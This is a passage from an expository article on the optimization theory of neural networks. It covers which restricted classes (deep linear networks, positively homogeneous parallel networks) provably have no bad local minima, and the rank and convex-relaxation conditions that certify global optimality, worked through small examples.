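# Provable Global Minima in Neural Networks: Which Restricted Classes Have Them, and the Conditions for Global Optimality

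## What would it mean to prove that a network has reached a global minimum?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training searches for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. The quantity that training minimises is not convex, so a method that only moves downhill may stop before reaching the lowest point. Large networks nevertheless often train to very low error, and since the 1980s theorists have tried to prove when this must happen. They have succeeded for some restricted classes: deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity; sums of identical subnetworks whose output scales as a power of the weights; networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a penalty on the weights; and networks with very many parameters. The theorems guarantee different things, and the differences are easiest to see on a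 network with two or three weights.

### The training problem

Suppose there are N examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ. A fully connected network with L weight matrices computes

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} ⋯ φ(W₁x)).

It multiplies the input by a matrix, applies a fixed function φ (the activation) to every entry, multiplies again, and so on. A common activation is the ReLU, max(t, 0). The number of matrices L is the depth, and the number of units in a hidden layer is its width. Writing W for all the weights together, training minimises

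F(W) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λΘ(W).

The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between target and output, for instance the squared error (y − z)², or log(1 + e^(−yz)) when the targets are labels of +1 or −1. Θ is a penalty on large weights, and λ ≥ 0 sets its strength. The usual choice of Θ is weight decay, the sum of the squared weights. A global minimum is a W at which F is as low as it can be for that network and those data. Reaching one does not guarantee that the network does well on new data.

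A function is convex if its value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. For a smooth convex function, a zero gradient is enough to prove a global minimum. Both losses above are convex in the output z, but the objective can still be non-convex in the weights, because weights from different layers are multiplied together. For example, a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, a and b, and a single training example whose input and target are both 1 has output ab and objective ½(ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (0, 0) has loss ½, so the objective is not convex.

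### Two weights, then three

The gradient of ½(ab − 1)² is (ab − 1)(b, a). It is zero at the critical points, which are the origin and every point on the curve ab = 1. The loss is zero on the curve and positive everywhere else, so the curve is exactly the set of global minima.

We can classify the origin using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose rows are (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). At the origin the rows are (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The loss along a = b = t is ½ − t² + ½t⁴, which falls as t moves away from 0, while the loss along a = −b rises. The origin is therefore a saddle, a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. A saddle is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there, so the origin is a strict saddle. On the curve ab = 1 the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², so the surface is flat along the curve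 and bends upwards across it.

*The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* (Levin, Kileel and Boumal, 2022) gives the general rule behind this calculation. The Hessian of such a composed loss is the sum of two terms. The first carries over the curvature of the loss in the outputs, and the second multiplies the slope of the loss by the second derivative of the map from weights to outputs. In the toy problem, the second term is (ab − 1) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). When the loss is convex in the outputs, only the second term can produce negative curvature, and it vanishes wherever the network fits its data exactly.

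Adding a third weight makes the origin a non-strict saddle. The gradient of ½(abc − 1)² is (abc − 1)(bc, ac, ab), which is zero on the surface abc = 1 and wherever at least two of the weights are zero. At a point (0, 0, c) the Hessian has eigenvalues c, −c and 0, so these points are strict saddles when c ≠ 0. At the origin every entry of the Hessian is zero. Along a = b = c = t the loss is ½ − t³ + ½t⁶, which is lower than ½ for small positive t and higher for negative t. The origin is therefore still a saddle, but first and second derivatives alone cannot distinguish it from a local minimum. *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks* (Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele) uses the same three-weight product to show how depth introduces such points.

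Training takes much longer with more weights. Gradient flow is the continuous version of gradient descent, in which the weights move at a speed equal to the downhill gradient. Under gradient flow, two weights that both start at 0.01 take about 4 units of time to reach ½, three weights take about 98, and five take about 333,000.

These saddles come from the parametrisation. At output z = 0 the loss ½(z − 1)² has slope −1, so increasing the output would lower the loss. The setting (5, 0) also gives output 0, but it is not a critical point. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, call such critical points "spurious" and distinguish them from "pure" ones, which are already critical in the space of functions the network can represent. Most of the literature uses "spurious" for any local minimum that is not global, and calling those minima "bad" instead avoids the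 confusion.

### Bad minima and bad valleys

A local minimum is a point that no small change of the weights improves, and it is bad if a better point exists elsewhere. The product problems above have no bad local minima. Levin and colleagues prove that a local minimum in the weights corresponds to a local minimum in the outputs, whatever the loss, exactly when the map from weights to outputs is open at that point, meaning that small changes of the weights reach every nearby output that the model can produce. Multiplication is open everywhere, even at the origin, where small weights give every small product, positive or negative. So at any local minimum in (a, b) or (a, b, c), the product z must be a local minimum of ½(z − 1)², and the only one is z = 1.

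With a ReLU on the hidden unit, the output becomes a·max(b, 0). Where b is negative, the output is 0 and stays 0 under any small change to a or b, so the map is not open there. The loss is constant at ½, so every point in that half-plane is a bad local minimum, and gradient descent that starts there never moves. Levin and colleagues conclude that openness fails somewhere for all neural networks in practical use, so a proof that such a network has no bad minima must use properties of the particular loss or data.

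Flat regions like this one trap gradient descent, but a path leads out of them along which the loss never rises. From any point with b < 0, one can move a to 1 while the loss stays at ½, then raise b to 1, which brings the loss down to zero. A valley is a connected piece of the set of weights at which the loss is at most some level c. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, define a bad valley as one that contains no global minimum.

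A bad minimum that is strictly lower than everything around it is a bad valley consisting of a single point. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b² + c²) to the three-weight loss in the toy family creates one. The Hessian at the origin becomes λ times the identity, so the origin becomes a strict local minimum with value ½, and every path out of it goes uphill first. The point (1, 1, 1) has value 3λ/2, which is lower whenever λ < 1/3.

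A bad valley need not contain a local minimum. The function (x² + x⁴)/(1 + x⁴) has only one local minimum, at x = 0, where it equals 0. Beyond x ≈ 1.55 it decreases towards 1, so a descent that starts at x = 3 drifts to infinity and never reaches the minimum. *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support* (2021) gives examples of bad valleys without bad minima and of bad minima without bad valleys, and therefore treats the two separately.

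### Four guarantees

Papers in this field often call a landscape "benign", but they use the word for several different theorems. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, reserve it for landscapes in which every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, and say "partially benign" when only one of the two holds. Others use it to mean only that downhill paths exist. It is safer to ask which of four statements an author has proved.

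1. No bad minima: every local minimum is global.
2. Paths: from every setting of the weights there is a continuous route to a global minimum along which the objective never rises.
3. Certificate: there is a test for a given point which, if the point passes, proves it a global minimum.
4. Arrival: a named algorithm, from stated starting points, ends at a global minimum.

Venturi and colleagues note that the path guarantee is equivalent to having no bad valleys. In the three-weight problem, the path can be given explicitly. If abc is positive, rescaling a until the product is 1 lowers the loss to zero. If abc is negative, shrinking a to zero lowers the loss to ½. Once some weight is zero, the other two can move to 1 without changing the loss, and raising the remaining weight from 0 to 1 then brings the loss to zero.

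Neither of the first two guarantees implies the other. The single ReLU unit has paths from everywhere but also a half-plane of bad minima, while the one-variable function above has no bad minimum but no path from x = 3. With weight decay, having no bad minima does imply paths, because the objective grows without limit in every direction, so each valley has a lowest point, and outside pathological cases that point is a local minimum. Without a penalty, the loss can keep decreasing without approaching the global minimum, even when both guarantees hold. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the three-weight problem the loss keeps decreasing along the sequence (−1/k, √k, 1/k), which runs off to infinity. With the factor ½ used here, the loss tends to ½, while the minimum is zero.

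A certificate can prove that a point is globally optimal no matter how many bad minima the landscape has, but it does not show how to find such a point. Landscape theorems sometimes also provide a certificate. If every critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, then any point with zero gradient and no negative Hessian eigenvalues is a global minimum. This test works for two weights but fails for three, because the origin passes it and is not even a local minimum.

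Practitioners want training to reach a global minimum, and landscape guarantees supply only part of the proof that it does. Sun and colleagues split the final error into the gap between where the algorithm stopped and where it would have ended with unlimited time, and the gap between that end point and the global minimum. Landscape theorems deal with the second gap. The standard way to prove that training reaches a global minimum combines three facts: there are no bad local minima, every saddle is strict, and the algorithm converges to some critical point. General theorems, which Vidal and colleagues review, then show that gradient descent avoids the saddles from almost every starting point.

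"Almost" has a concrete meaning in the two-weight problem. Under gradient flow a² − b² never changes, and the product p = ab changes at the rate (1 − p)(a² + b²). So p tends to 1 from every start except those on the line a = −b, which has zero area and leads into the origin. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to show that, for a small nonlinear network, the starts from which gradient flow converges to a strict saddle form a set of measure zero. The condition that the algorithm converges is also needed, because some functions have no minimum. For example, the only critical point of x² − y² is a strict saddle at the origin.

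An algorithm can reach a global minimum even if the loss landscape has bad regions, because it may avoid them from most starting points. Most proofs for very wide networks take this approach.

The existence of a path to a global minimum does not ensure that gradient descent gets there in reasonable time. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks by replacing matrices with multi-input products arranged in a tree. For every target such a network can represent exactly, they prove that there are no bad valleys, and that a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest norm that yields the same function. The class still contains targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps. One cause they identify is a severe form of non-strict saddle.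 When the target is the parity of n bits, the loss near a certain half-learned point can fall by at most a constant times the distance from that point raised to the power n/2 + 1.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions, and a convex problem underneath

A condition is necessary for a global minimum if every global minimum satisfies it, and sufficient if every point that satisfies it is a global minimum. For a smooth non-convex objective, a zero gradient is necessary but not sufficient. A condition that is only sufficient can confirm that a point is a global minimum, but a point that fails it may still be one. The same distinction applies to conditions on whole landscapes. For example, Sun and colleagues report that the single unit a·φ(b) has no bad minima if and only if φ never has a local minimum or maximum at a point where its value is zero. The ReLU and t² violate this condition, while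 t² + 1 and all strictly increasing functions satisfy it.

Many proofs that a point is optimal share one idea, which is to find a convex problem that lies below the non-convex one and touches it. Take the two-weight problem with weight decay,

½(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²), with 0 < λ < 1.

For a given output z = ab, the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) is at least λ|z|, because a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. The objective is therefore never below ½(z − 1)² + λ|z|, which is convex in z and, for 0 < λ < 1, has its minimum at z = 1 − λ. The weights a = b = √(1 − λ) reach that minimum value, so they are a global minimum of the non-convex problem. The proof does not require a search through weight space.

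The convex problem also provides a certificate. A pair (a, b) is a global minimum if and only if

(i) (1 − ab)ab = (λ/2)(a² + b²), and
(ii) |1 − ab| ≤ λ.

Condition (i) holds at every critical point, including the origin, so it is necessary but far from sufficient. Condition (ii) fails at the origin because 1 > λ, but it is not sufficient alone either. For example, the point a = 10, b = 0.1 satisfies (ii) but violates (i).

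Vidal and colleagues prove the matrix version, which approximates a matrix Y by a product UVᵀ whose inner width is free. The sum of the singular values of the product replaces |z|, and (ii) becomes the requirement that the largest singular value of Y − UVᵀ be at most λ. Checking a critical point therefore requires computing one number. If that value exceeds λ, its singular vectors give a new hidden unit that lowers the objective when added with a small weight.

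The same method applies to other networks. One finds the smallest penalty with which the network can produce a given set of outputs, then checks whether that penalty is a convex function of the outputs. Often it is not. For a product z of three weights, the smallest penalty is proportional to |z|^(2/3), and Kamber and Parhi work with the general form for L factors, |z|^(2/L). For L ≥ 3 this function has a sharp point at zero and flattens out on either side, so the lower bound still holds and still touches the objective, but minimizing it is no longer a convex problem.

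## When is a critical point of a deep linear network a global minimum?

A deep linear network has no activation function, so it computes f(x) = W_L⋯W₁x. The product P = W_L⋯W₁ is a single matrix, so the network can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has. Theorists study these networks because training them is still a non-convex problem but is simple enough to analyze fully. For squared loss without a penalty, and under mild conditions on the data, they can now classify every critical point.

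Let the inputs be the columns of a matrix X and the targets the columns of Y. Up to a constant factor, the objective is

F = ½‖PX − Y‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. As a function of P alone, this is ordinary least squares, which is convex. If XXᵀ is invertible, meaning that the inputs span the whole input space, the only minimiser is

R* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

Whether the network can produce R* depends on its widths. The rank of P, which is its number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed the smallest width k in the network, counting the input and output layers. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, P can be any matrix of the right shape. Otherwise the network has a bottleneck, and P can only be a matrix of rank at most k. These matrices do not form a convex set. For example, when k = 1, the 2×2 diagonal matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0,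 1) are in the set, but their midpoint has rank 2.

The best linear map and its loss are still easy to compute without training. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by singular value. Applied to the fitted outputs R*X, it gives the best P of rank k as ÛÛᵀR*, where the columns of Û are the output directions of the k largest pieces. The theorems below matter because they describe the loss landscape that gradient descent moves through.

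### Every local minimum is global

Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved the first result in 1989, for networks whose input and output have the same size and whose single hidden layer is narrower. They showed that every local minimum is global if XXᵀ and XYᵀ are invertible and Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ has distinct eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of R*X. Baldi and Hornik conjectured the same for deeper networks.

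Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for any depth and any hidden widths, assuming that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, the output is no wider than the input, and Σ has distinct eigenvalues. Under these assumptions, every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle. All the saddles are strict when there is one hidden layer, but some are not when there are more, so a proof cannot rely on the gradient and the Hessian alone. Kawaguchi therefore shows that at any candidate local minimum, arbitrarily small changes to the weights can raise the rank of the product without changing the loss. At the higher rank, the second-order conditions are enough to prove global optimality.

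He also extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network switches on at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over that randomness leaves a linear network, so the result does not describe an actual ReLU network.

A year later Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, gave a simpler proof with weaker assumptions, namely that X and Y have full row rank. From any local minimum, small changes that preserve the loss lead to another local minimum at which P has the largest possible rank, k. Near such a point, every matrix of rank at most k close to P is a product of weights close to the current ones, so a local minimum in the weights is also a local minimum of the least-squares problem over matrices of rank at most k. Every local minimum of that problem is global, because a solution that uses a direction with a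 smaller singular value in place of one with a larger singular value can rotate towards the latter, steadily decreasing the loss.

For one hidden layer, Vidal and colleagues review results that require no condition on the data. For deeper networks with a bottleneck, the literature conflicts. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) cites earlier work as showing that a bad local minimum can exist without the assumptions on the data. Trager and colleagues state that squared loss has no bad local minima for any data, and their proof supports this whenever XXᵀ is invertible. They show that if P has rank below k and is not optimal, small changes to the weights can keep P fixed but make the gradient non-zero, which could not happen at a local minimum.

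Some of these points look like minima to second order. Suppose the widths are 2, 1, 1, 2, X is the identity, and the target is diag(1, 0), which does not have full row rank. At W₁ = (0, 1), W₂ = 0 and W₃ = (0, 1)ᵀ, the gradient is zero, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and the loss is ½. Moving to W₁ = (t, 1), W₂ = t² and W₃ = (t, 1)ᵀ changes the loss to ½(1 − t⁴ + 2t⁶ + t⁸), which is below ½ for small nonzero t. The point is therefore a saddle, but the loss decreases only at fourth order in t along this path.

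### A rank test for critical points

Kawaguchi's theorem divides critical points into two kinds but gives no way to recognise either. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2017), in *Global Optimality Conditions for Deep Neural Networks*, provided a test that distinguishes them. They assume that there are at least as many examples as input dimensions and as output dimensions, and that XXᵀ and YXᵀ have full rank. They also assume, only to simplify the notation, that the singular values of R*X are distinct.

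Without a bottleneck (k equals the smaller of the input and output widths), a critical point is a global minimum if P has rank k and a saddle otherwise.

The proof goes as follows.

1. Replace the product by a free matrix R. The loss can never go below the minimum of ½‖RX − Y‖², which only R* attains. Any weights whose product is R* are therefore a global minimum.
2. Let E = (PX − Y)Xᵀ, the gradient of the least-squares loss with respect to P. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the matrix Wᵢ is (W_L⋯Wᵢ₊₁)ᵀ E (Wᵢ₋₁⋯W₁)ᵀ.
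3. Suppose the output is no wider than the input, so that k is the output width. The gradient with respect to W₁ is AᵀE, where A = W_L⋯W₂. Since P = AW₁ has rank k, A must have rank k too, and so Aᵀ sends no non-zero vector to zero.
4. At a critical point AᵀE = 0, hence E = 0. The least-squares problem has only one solution with zero gradient, so P = R*, and the point is a global minimum.
5. If the input is narrower than the output, the same argument works with the last matrix. Its gradient is EBᵀ with B = W_{L−1}⋯W₁, and B has full rank.
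6. Conversely, R* has rank k because YXᵀ does. A critical point at which P has lower rank therefore misses the minimum, and by Kawaguchi's theorem it is a saddle.

Kawaguchi had not covered outputs wider than the input, so Yun and colleagues had to rule out local maxima there. If the product of all matrices but the last is non-zero, the loss curves upwards as the last matrix moves in some direction. If that product is zero, then P is zero, and tiny weight changes can turn P into either a small non-zero matrix Δ or −Δ. The average of the two resulting losses exceeds the loss at P = 0 by ½‖ΔX‖², so at least one of them is higher.

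Only step 6 uses the assumption that YXᵀ has full rank. If the target were diag(3, 0) with X the identity, the product at a global minimum would have rank 1 even in a network of width 2, so a full-rank product would still be sufficient for global optimality but no longer necessary.

In practice, training doesn't stop at an exact critical point, but step 3 has an approximate version. Let s be the smallest singular value of A, σ the smallest singular value of X, and g the norm of the gradient with respect to W₁. Then g ≥ s‖E‖, and the loss exceeds its minimum by at most g²/(2s²σ²). With g = 0.01, s = 0.1 and σ = 1, the excess is at most 0.005. The bound becomes useless as s approaches zero, that is, as the product of the later layers comes close to losing rank.

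With a bottleneck, full rank is necessary but not sufficient. Let p be a layer of the smallest width k. A critical point is a global minimum if and only if P has rank k and the columns of W_L⋯W_{p+1} span the same space as the columns of Û. Every other critical point is a saddle.

We can see where the extra condition comes from by splitting the product at the bottleneck into P = AB, where A has k columns and B has k rows. When P has rank k, Yun and colleagues show that the point is critical exactly when AᵀE = 0 and EBᵀ = 0. The first equation is the least-squares condition for B with A fixed, and it makes P the projection of R* onto the column space of A. The second requires that space to be spanned by singular directions of R*X, but any k of these directions satisfy it. Trager and colleagues count the possibilities. If R* is a 10×10 matrix and the bottleneck has width 3, there are 120 critical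 products of rank 3, one for each choice of three directions out of ten, and only the choice of the top three is a local minimum. They also show that, when the singular values are distinct and positive, the number of independent descent directions at each of the others equals the number of pairs in which P keeps a direction with a smaller singular value and omits one with a larger singular value.

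### The target diag(3, 1)

The smallest interesting case has two inputs and two outputs, with X equal to the identity and the target Y = diag(3, 1). Then R* = Y, which has singular values 3 and 1, and its top singular direction is the first axis.

With one hidden unit, the weights are two vectors u and v, and P = uvᵀ. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Yv = |v|²u and Yu = |u|²v.

If either vector is zero, so is the other, because Y is invertible. Otherwise, substituting one equation into the other gives Y²v = |u|²|v|²v, so v is an eigenvector of Y² = diag(9, 1) and lies along one of the axes. The only products at critical points are therefore diag(3, 0), diag(0, 1) and 0. The loss at each is half its squared distance to diag(3, 1).

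| Product P | Loss | One hidden unit | Two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 1) | 0 | out of reach | global minimum |
| diag(3, 0) | 0.5 | global minimum | saddle |
| diag(0, 1) | 4.5 | saddle | saddle |
| 0 | 5 | saddle | saddle |

The rank condition alone rules out the zero product but not diag(0, 1), which has rank 1, the maximum with one hidden unit. This matrix is not a global minimum, because its columns lie along the second axis instead of the first. One descent path from it is P = (1 + 2 sin²θ)wwᵀ, where w = (sin θ, cos θ). P has rank 1 at every angle and goes from diag(0, 1) at θ = 0 to diag(3, 0) at θ = 90°. The loss along the path is ½(10 − (1 + 2 sin²θ)²), which falls steadily from 4.5 at θ = 0 to 3 at 45° and 0.5 at 90°.

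With two hidden units, P can be any 2×2 matrix, and a critical point is a global minimum only if its product has rank 2. The product diag(3, 0) has rank 1, so it no longer qualifies. Suppose both weight matrices equal diag(√3, 0), which leaves the second hidden unit unused. Changing the second diagonal entry of both matrices from 0 to t gives P = diag(3, t²) and a loss of ½(t² − 1)². This is the two-weight problem again, starting from its saddle at the origin. The best point of the narrow network is therefore a saddle of the wider one.

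At width 2, whether diag(3, 0) is critical depends on how it is factored into the two weight matrices. With the factors diag(√3, 1) and diag(√3, 0), for example, the gradient is not zero, so gradient descent can lower the loss. At width 1, every way of writing diag(3, 0) as uvᵀ is critical. Trager and colleagues call the width-1 critical point pure and the width-2 one spurious.

Global minima are never isolated either. With one hidden unit, they are u = (c, 0) and v = (3/c, 0) for every non-zero c, which form two separate curves, one for positive c and one for negative c. Trager and colleagues prove that, in general, the weights that produce a given P of the maximal rank k form 2ᵇ separate pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly k. The example has two pieces at width 1, two at width 2 and one at width 3. Achour and colleagues give a formula for all global minima, which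 inserts an arbitrary invertible matrix and its inverse between neighbouring layers and fills the spare units with arbitrary numbers that don't affect the product.

### Which saddles are strict

Achour and colleagues also classified the saddles, under Kawaguchi's assumptions and with at least as many examples as input dimensions. Let r be the rank of P at a critical point. If P does not consist of the top r singular directions of R*X, the point is a strict saddle at any depth. In the example, diag(0, 1) is therefore a strict saddle. If P does consist of the top r directions and r equals k, the point is a global minimum. If P consists of the top r directions but r is less than k, as with diag(3, 0) or 0 at width 2, the point can be either a strict or a non-strict saddle, depending on the ranks inside the network.

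We can tell whether a saddle is strict by arranging the weight matrices in a circle, with XYᵀ between W₁ and W_L. Removing any two weight matrices leaves two arcs, and the product of the matrices in each arc (the identity if the arc is empty) has rank at least r. If at least one of the two products has rank exactly r for every pair removed, the saddle is non-strict. If both products have rank greater than r for some pair, the saddle is strict, because changing those two matrices together lowers the loss at second order.

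To see the difference, let three 2×2 matrices all equal diag(∛3, 0), so that P = diag(3, 0). Removing any two matrices leaves the third in an arc of rank 1, so the saddle is non-strict. Setting all three lower-right entries to t gives a loss of ½(t³ − 1)², which has no second-order term. If the middle matrix is instead diag(∛3, 1), the product is the same and the gradient is still zero, but removing the outer two matrices leaves arcs of rank 2. Setting only the lower-right entries of those two matrices to t gives a loss of ½(t² − 1)², which has a negative second-order term, so the saddle is strict.

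With one hidden layer, removing the two weight matrices leaves two arcs, XYᵀ and the identity on the hidden layer. Both have rank at least k, which is more than r, so every saddle is strict, as Kawaguchi found, and the Hessian test that certified minima in the two-weight problem works here too. With three or more matrices the Hessian test fails, but the rank test of Yun and colleagues still works. Achour and colleagues show that non-strict saddles occur at exactly k values of the loss, one for each rank from 0 to k − 1. In the example at width 2 those values are 5 and 0.5. These saddles matter in practice because gradient methods can spend a long time near them.

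Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, survey results on networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the output, and their account is consistent with this picture. They also give a way to find descent and ascent directions at a saddle, even when these cannot be identified from the Hessian.

### Other convex losses

Steps 2 to 4 of the proof use only the convexity of the loss in P. So for any differentiable convex loss, such as the logistic loss, a critical point of a network without a bottleneck is a global minimum whenever P has full rank. The converse fails because the matrix that minimizes the loss may have lower rank. This argument does not settle whether a critical point of lower rank could be a bad local minimum.

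*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) proved that every local minimum is global if the loss is convex and differentiable and the network has no bottleneck, with no assumption about the data. E now denotes the gradient of this loss with respect to P. Because the loss is convex, E = 0 implies a global minimum. If the product of all layers but the last sends no non-zero vector to zero, then setting the gradient with respect to the last matrix to zero gives E = 0, as in step 5. Otherwise, some hidden layer has a direction that carries no signal, and small changes to the outgoing weights in that direction leave P unchanged. Each point obtained this way is still a local minimum, so its gradient is zero. Comparing the gradient equations at these points removes the later matrices one at a time, until only E = 0 remains.

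The argument needs a local minimum, because the origin is a critical point of every network with two or more weight matrices, whether or not it is a global minimum. The argument does not guarantee that a minimum exists. With the logistic loss and perfectly separable data, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the network has no local minima and the theorem holds trivially.

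If a convex loss is not differentiable, a linear network can have a local minimum that is not global, even without a bottleneck. Laurent and von Brecht give an example with the loss |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1 of an output (x, y), whose minimum is −1. The network has one input with value 1, one hidden unit and two outputs. Setting the first weight to 0 and the output weights to (1, 0) gives a loss of 0. Changing the first weight to ε and the output weights to (1 + a, b) changes the loss to |ε|(1 + a) − εb, which is not negative when a and b are small. The original point is therefore a local minimum, but its loss is above the global minimum of −1.

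With a bottleneck, the result depends more delicately on the squared loss. Trager and colleagues prove that, for any smooth convex loss, the product of the weight matrices at a bad local minimum must have the maximal rank k. They also prove that the loss has bad minima as a function of the weights exactly when it has them on the set of matrices of rank at most k. Squared loss has none, because of a special property of the Euclidean distance to this set. They compare this distance to the distance from a point to a circle, which generically has two critical points wherever the point lies, whereas the distance to an ellipse has two or four, depending on the point.

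Reweighting the squared errors can create a bad local minimum. In the diag(3, 1) example with one hidden unit, suppose the squared errors in the two off-diagonal entries count four times. The loss is still smooth and convex in P, and diag(3, 0) still has loss 0.5. At u = v = (0, 1), the product is diag(0, 1) and the loss is 4.5. Changing the first entries of u and v to small numbers s and t makes the top-left entry of P equal to st, which lowers the loss by about 3st. The off-diagonal entries become s and t, which raises the loss by 2(s² + t²). This increase is at least 4|st|, so the loss cannot fall, and the saddle has become a bad local minimum. With ordinary weights, the off-diagonal entries add only ½(s² + t²), so small, equal, nonzero s and t lower the loss.

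Trager and colleagues applied general linear changes of this kind to the squared loss for 3×3 matrices of rank one. The number of critical products, counting complex solutions, rose from 3 to 39, and in random trials they found cases with several real local minima. So for a narrow linear network trained with another convex loss, there is no general guarantee that every local minimum is global. Weight decay can also create bad minima in networks with three or more weight matrices, even with squared loss.

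The squared-loss result extends to some networks with built-in structure. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) studies bottleneck networks whose output should stay the same when a symmetry, such as a rotation by a fixed angle, acts on the input. Building the invariance into the weights and training on transformed copies of every example give the same critical points among the matrices of bounded rank, and all of them are saddles except the global optimum. A penalty that only encourages invariance adds more critical points, but these are all saddles.

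### Linear networks close to the identity

A residual network adds each layer's input to its output. Its linear version computes (I + W_L)⋯(I + W₁)x, where I is the identity matrix and all layers have equal width. In *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt and Tengyu Ma study this network's expected squared loss when the targets are y = Rx plus Gaussian noise and the matrix R has positive determinant. They prove that any critical point where every Wᵢ has largest singular value below 1 is a global minimum.

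Yun and colleagues derive this from their rank test. When Wᵢ shrinks every nonzero vector, x + Wᵢx is zero only if x is, so I + Wᵢ is invertible. The product of invertible matrices has full rank, so the test applies. The derivation does not need the assumption about the sign of the determinant, so they drop it.

Dropping the assumption that R has positive determinant gains nothing, however. Shrinking each Wᵢ to zero turns I + Wᵢ into the identity without making it singular, so its determinant must be positive, and so must that of the product. If R has negative determinant, no weights in this region can produce it, and the theorem holds only because the region contains no critical points. If the determinant is positive, R is a product of sufficiently many matrices close to the identity, so a deep enough network does have a global minimum in the region. But the theorem does not guarantee that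 gradient descent stays there. Yun and colleagues extend the rank test to nonlinear layers, but only when training may vary each layer as a free function instead of adjusting a fixed set of weights.

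## What guarantees hold for parallel networks that are positively homogeneous?

Once a network has an activation function, its outputs no longer depend on the weights through a single matrix, so the rank tests for linear networks stop working. But in ReLU networks, as in matrix products, multiplying all the weights by a non-negative number a multiplies the output by a fixed power of a. Benjamin Haeffele and René Vidal showed that this property is enough for proofs of global optimality in networks built from many parallel subnetworks, provided that the penalty on the weights scales in the same way. *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond* (2015) proved the theorems for a wide range of models, and *Global Optimality in Neural Network Training* (2017) presented them for neural networks.

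### A sum of subnetworks

A parallel network adds up the outputs of r subnetworks that share an architecture but not their weights. Let wᵢ be all the weights of subnetwork i, and let φ(wᵢ) be its outputs on all N training examples, arranged in a matrix. The output of the whole network is

Z = φ(w₁) + … + φ(w_r).

Z has M entries, where M is N times the number of outputs per example. The simplest subnetwork is a single ReLU unit with incoming weights v and outgoing weights u, which computes u·max(vᵀx, 0). A parallel network of r such units is an ordinary network with r hidden units.

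The subnetwork must be positively homogeneous of some degree p > 0, meaning that φ(aw) = aᵖφ(w) for every a ≥ 0. A ReLU unit has degree 2, because doubling both its input and output weights quadruples its output. A fully connected ReLU subnetwork with L weight matrices and no bias terms has degree L. Convolutions, max-pooling and leaky ReLUs preserve homogeneity, but sigmoid activations do not.

Training minimises

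F(w₁, …, w_r) = ℓ(Z) + λ[θ(w₁) + … + θ(w_r)],

where ℓ is convex and differentiable in the outputs and λ > 0. The penalty θ is never negative, and it must have the same degree p as φ. For single units, weight decay θ = ½(|u|² + |v|²) has the right degree. For subnetworks with three or more matrices it does not, and the next section describes the bad minima that can result. A penalty of matching degree for L matrices is the product of their norms, or the average of the L-th powers of their norms.

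The penalty θ must also limit how large an output a subnetwork can produce for a given penalty value. If θ were |v|² alone, one could halve v and double u, which leaves the unit's output unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero for any output. Within this limit, θ can take many forms, and it can be infinite for forbidden weights, such as negative ones. *Structured Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Haeffele and Vidal, 2017) uses this freedom for linear units, choosing penalties that give the factors a desired structure, and applies the method to calcium imaging and hyperspectral images.

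### The convex problem underneath

Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. For an output matrix Z, let Ω(Z) be the smallest total penalty over all sets of subnetworks, of any size, that together produce Z, or infinity if no such set exists. For linear units with weight decay, Ω(Z) is the sum of the singular values of Z.

Ω is convex because it is positively homogeneous and subadditive. Multiplying every weight by a^(1/p) multiplies both the outputs and the penalty by a, so Ω(aZ) = aΩ(Z). Placing the lowest-penalty network for Z in parallel with the lowest-penalty network for Z′ gives a network that produces Z + Z′, so Ω(Z + Z′) ≤ Ω(Z) + Ω(Z′).

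The scaling argument requires the network and the penalty to have the same degree of homogeneity. In the problem with three weights a, b and c, the smallest ordinary weight decay penalty for a given product z = abc was proportional to |z|^(2/3), which is not convex. The penalty (|a|³ + |b|³ + |c|³)/3 has degree 3, like the product, and its smallest value for a given z is |z|, which is convex.

The addition argument needs enough subnetworks. M of them always suffice, because one can remove any excess by rescaling:

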